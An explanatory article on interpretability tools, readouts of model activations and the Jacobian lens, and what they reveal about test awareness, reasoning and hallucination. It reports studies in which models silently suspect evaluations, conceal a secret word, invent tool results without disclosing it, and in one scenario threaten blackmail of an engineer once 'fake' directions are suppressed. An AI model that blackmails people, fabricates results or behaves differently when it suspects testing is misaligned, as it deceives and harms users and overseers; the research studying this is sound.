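Anthropic also uses readouts to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In a scenario that gives Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, one readout included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had voiced no suspicion.

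Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. They took readouts at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as "aware" if a language model found a reference to being tested in any of the readouts.

Researchers compared 16 safety and capability tests with real use. On ten of the tests, more than 5% of responses counted as "aware", and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. In real use of Anthropic's coding tool, only 2 of 50 conversations counted as "aware", and both were about designing tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% for a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

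Second, they steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The rate rose or fell accordingly on all six tests. Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the measure usually moves in the right direction but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how often the model suspects a test. With 50 readouts per response, even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per readout would make about 5% of responses count as "aware", if the errors were independent.

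The measure may also pick up something weaker than suspicion. One readout was counted as "aware" even though it contained only the observation that a problem matched the format of a known benchmark. A verbalizer that recognized such formats would pass the first and third checks even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its situation. Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but it shows only that the verbalizer can detect an idea the researchers inserted. To show that the model treated the situation as a test, in the sense of claim 3, they would need evidence that it acted on this idea.

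### Can a readout identify the cause of an answer?

Bazzani and Mossing tested readouts on a question much closer to rationalization. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, they removed the square and ran the model again to see whether the answer changed. They then used a language model to predict from the readout alone whether the square had influenced the original answer.

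An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concerned only whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. The newer test concerns what the model would have done without the square, as claim 5 requires. Performance improved during the first 100 training steps and then levelled off. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped much, although they improved results on most of the other tests.

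They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Readouts and several other internal methods predicted this no better than reading the transcript alone. A readout can therefore suggest that the model represented a hint, but finding out whether the hint affected its behaviour still requires a second run without it.

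Readouts are more useful for finding information that a model has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from readouts of its own activations than from the text itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original models' activations from those of the secret-keeping versions, and readouts of the differences revealed the word for most of the models.

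Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing this. Some readouts from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the records as not real. Such readouts are closer to evidence for claim 3 than a probe for the true answer would be. However, results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare autoencoders.

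### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words rather than sentences, without using a second model. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find ideas that a model could express, whether or not it is about to (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

They start by measuring how a small change to an activation at layer *l* and token *t* would change the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, *t′*. The result is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian, with an entry for each pair of numbers in the two activations. They average these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

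*Jₗ = average of ∂(last-layer activation at t′) / ∂(layer-l activation at t)*

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by this average table and then apply the model's own output layer:

*word scores = output layer (Jₗ h)*

The logit lens skips the multiplication by *Jₗ*, so it works only where a middle layer already stores information in the same format as the last layer. Suppose an activation has two numbers. A middle layer stores "blue" in the first, but the output layer computes the score for "blue" from the second. The logit lens applied to (1, 0) then gives "blue" a score of 0. If later layers usually copy the first number into the second, the Jacobian lens turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), which gives "blue" a score of 1.

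An activation can lead to a word in one context for reasons specific to that context. Averaging over many prompts isolates the activation's general tendency to make the word more likely, either immediately or later.

*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, and then showed body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

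### Report, reasoning and automatic processing

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words in the lens affect what a model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They measured how far the activations pointed along the lens's directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then named rugby.

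The method is designed to find activations that make words more likely, so some connection with what the model reports is built in. The researchers therefore also constructed a direction for each concept without the lens and split it into two parts. A small number of lens directions could reproduce one part, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder.

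The lens also provides evidence about reasoning. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate idea also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so "spider" was probably not just another way of representing "8".

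Other tasks did not depend on the lens's contents in this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in a language such as Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, but only the question about authors depended on it.

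A word in the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model is using that idea for its current task. The lens can also miss an idea that the model is using. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in roughly the right place, yet no character count appears in the lens until someone asks the model for it.

If an answer depends on this kind of automatic processing, the model may have no good way to report what produced it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, compare the model's limited access to its own processing with choice blindness in people. They add that the evidence for models is still thin. On this view, a model could give a false explanation because it lacks access to its own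 processing, without concealing anything.

A model can also depend less on the strongest lens directions when it reasons in writing. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these directions, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on mathematics problems it solved in writing than on the same problems answered immediately. They think the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

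### Commentaries and replications

Anthropic invited the commentaries, which mostly discuss consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark and see close parallels with the brain's "global workspace", a shared channel that makes information available for speech and reasoning. They also list differences, such as the model's lack of a body and of lasting memories of events. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness find the case for such a workspace suggestive but inconclusive, and remain highly uncertain whether models have experiences. For judging explanations, it matters only that some information is available for report and some is not, whether or not the model feels anything.

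Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, gives the most detailed assessment of the method. He is convinced that models keep intermediate ideas in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives a useful approximation of it. He and two collaborators tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on several languages and on typing errors, and found that swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported.

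Their attempts to reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to their own mistakes or a weaker model. In problems like the one about the spider, swapping in the new answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate idea, so the model might have associated the clue directly with the answer. Nanda suspects the facts were too easy, since pairs such as France and Paris are already closely related in the model's vocabulary.

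A post titled *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a clearer failure on this much older model, where the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. By contrast, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the lens was better than other linear methods at picking out slowly changing information that affects the output on several open models. The lens probably works on many current models, but researchers need to check it on each one.

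Nanda expects the lens to miss important ideas and produce many false positives. It covers only concepts that match a single token, and its average over many contexts only roughly indicates what an activation does in one of them. He recommends using it to suggest hypotheses about strange behaviour, but is less confident about using it to confirm them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 normally never resorts to blackmail in the scenario with the compromising information, and that the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these and related directions, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. This suggests that the model acted on the idea of being tested, which readouts of suspicion alone don't show. But Nanda points out that suppressing "fake" may also stop the model from writing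 the word, and what the model writes affects what it does next. He still expects part of the effect to be real.

### The lamp that wasn't in the picture

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* applies the lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which often reports objects that are not in a picture. When asked questions such as "Is there a lamp in this image?", the model answered "yes" for all 39 pictures without the object and all 39 with it.

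The lens can rank all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary at the positions of the image tokens. A lower rank means a stronger signal.

| Object | Median rank |
|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 |
| Not in the picture, but named in the question | 111 |
| Not in the picture and not named | 430 |

The study then gave the model a choice, such as "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", once in each order. The model was right 77 times out of 78, if answers such as "Dalmatian" count as "dog". Its one real mistake was calling a phone a car.

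The model had evidently encoded the objects in the pictures, so poor vision can't explain most of the false "yes" answers. The forced choice is stronger evidence of this than the ranks alone, because it shows that the model could use what it had encoded to answer a question.

The results don't establish the study's further suggestion that the model's internal state registers the lamp's absence. In the forced choice, the model could have picked the dog because the signal for "dog" was strong, without representing anything about the lamp. A yes-or-no question is harder because the model has to decide whether a weak signal for "lamp" is weak enough to count as absence. That signal is also not negligible, since naming the lamp in the question, which came before the picture, raised "lamp" from around rank 430 to 111.

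The false "yes" also doesn't look like a lie, since the model gives the same answer whether or not the object is there. The study attributes the errors to a bias towards "yes". It also notes that the ordinary logit lens separates present from absent objects as well as the newer tool does in the language model's layers, so this result doesn't depend on the newer tool.
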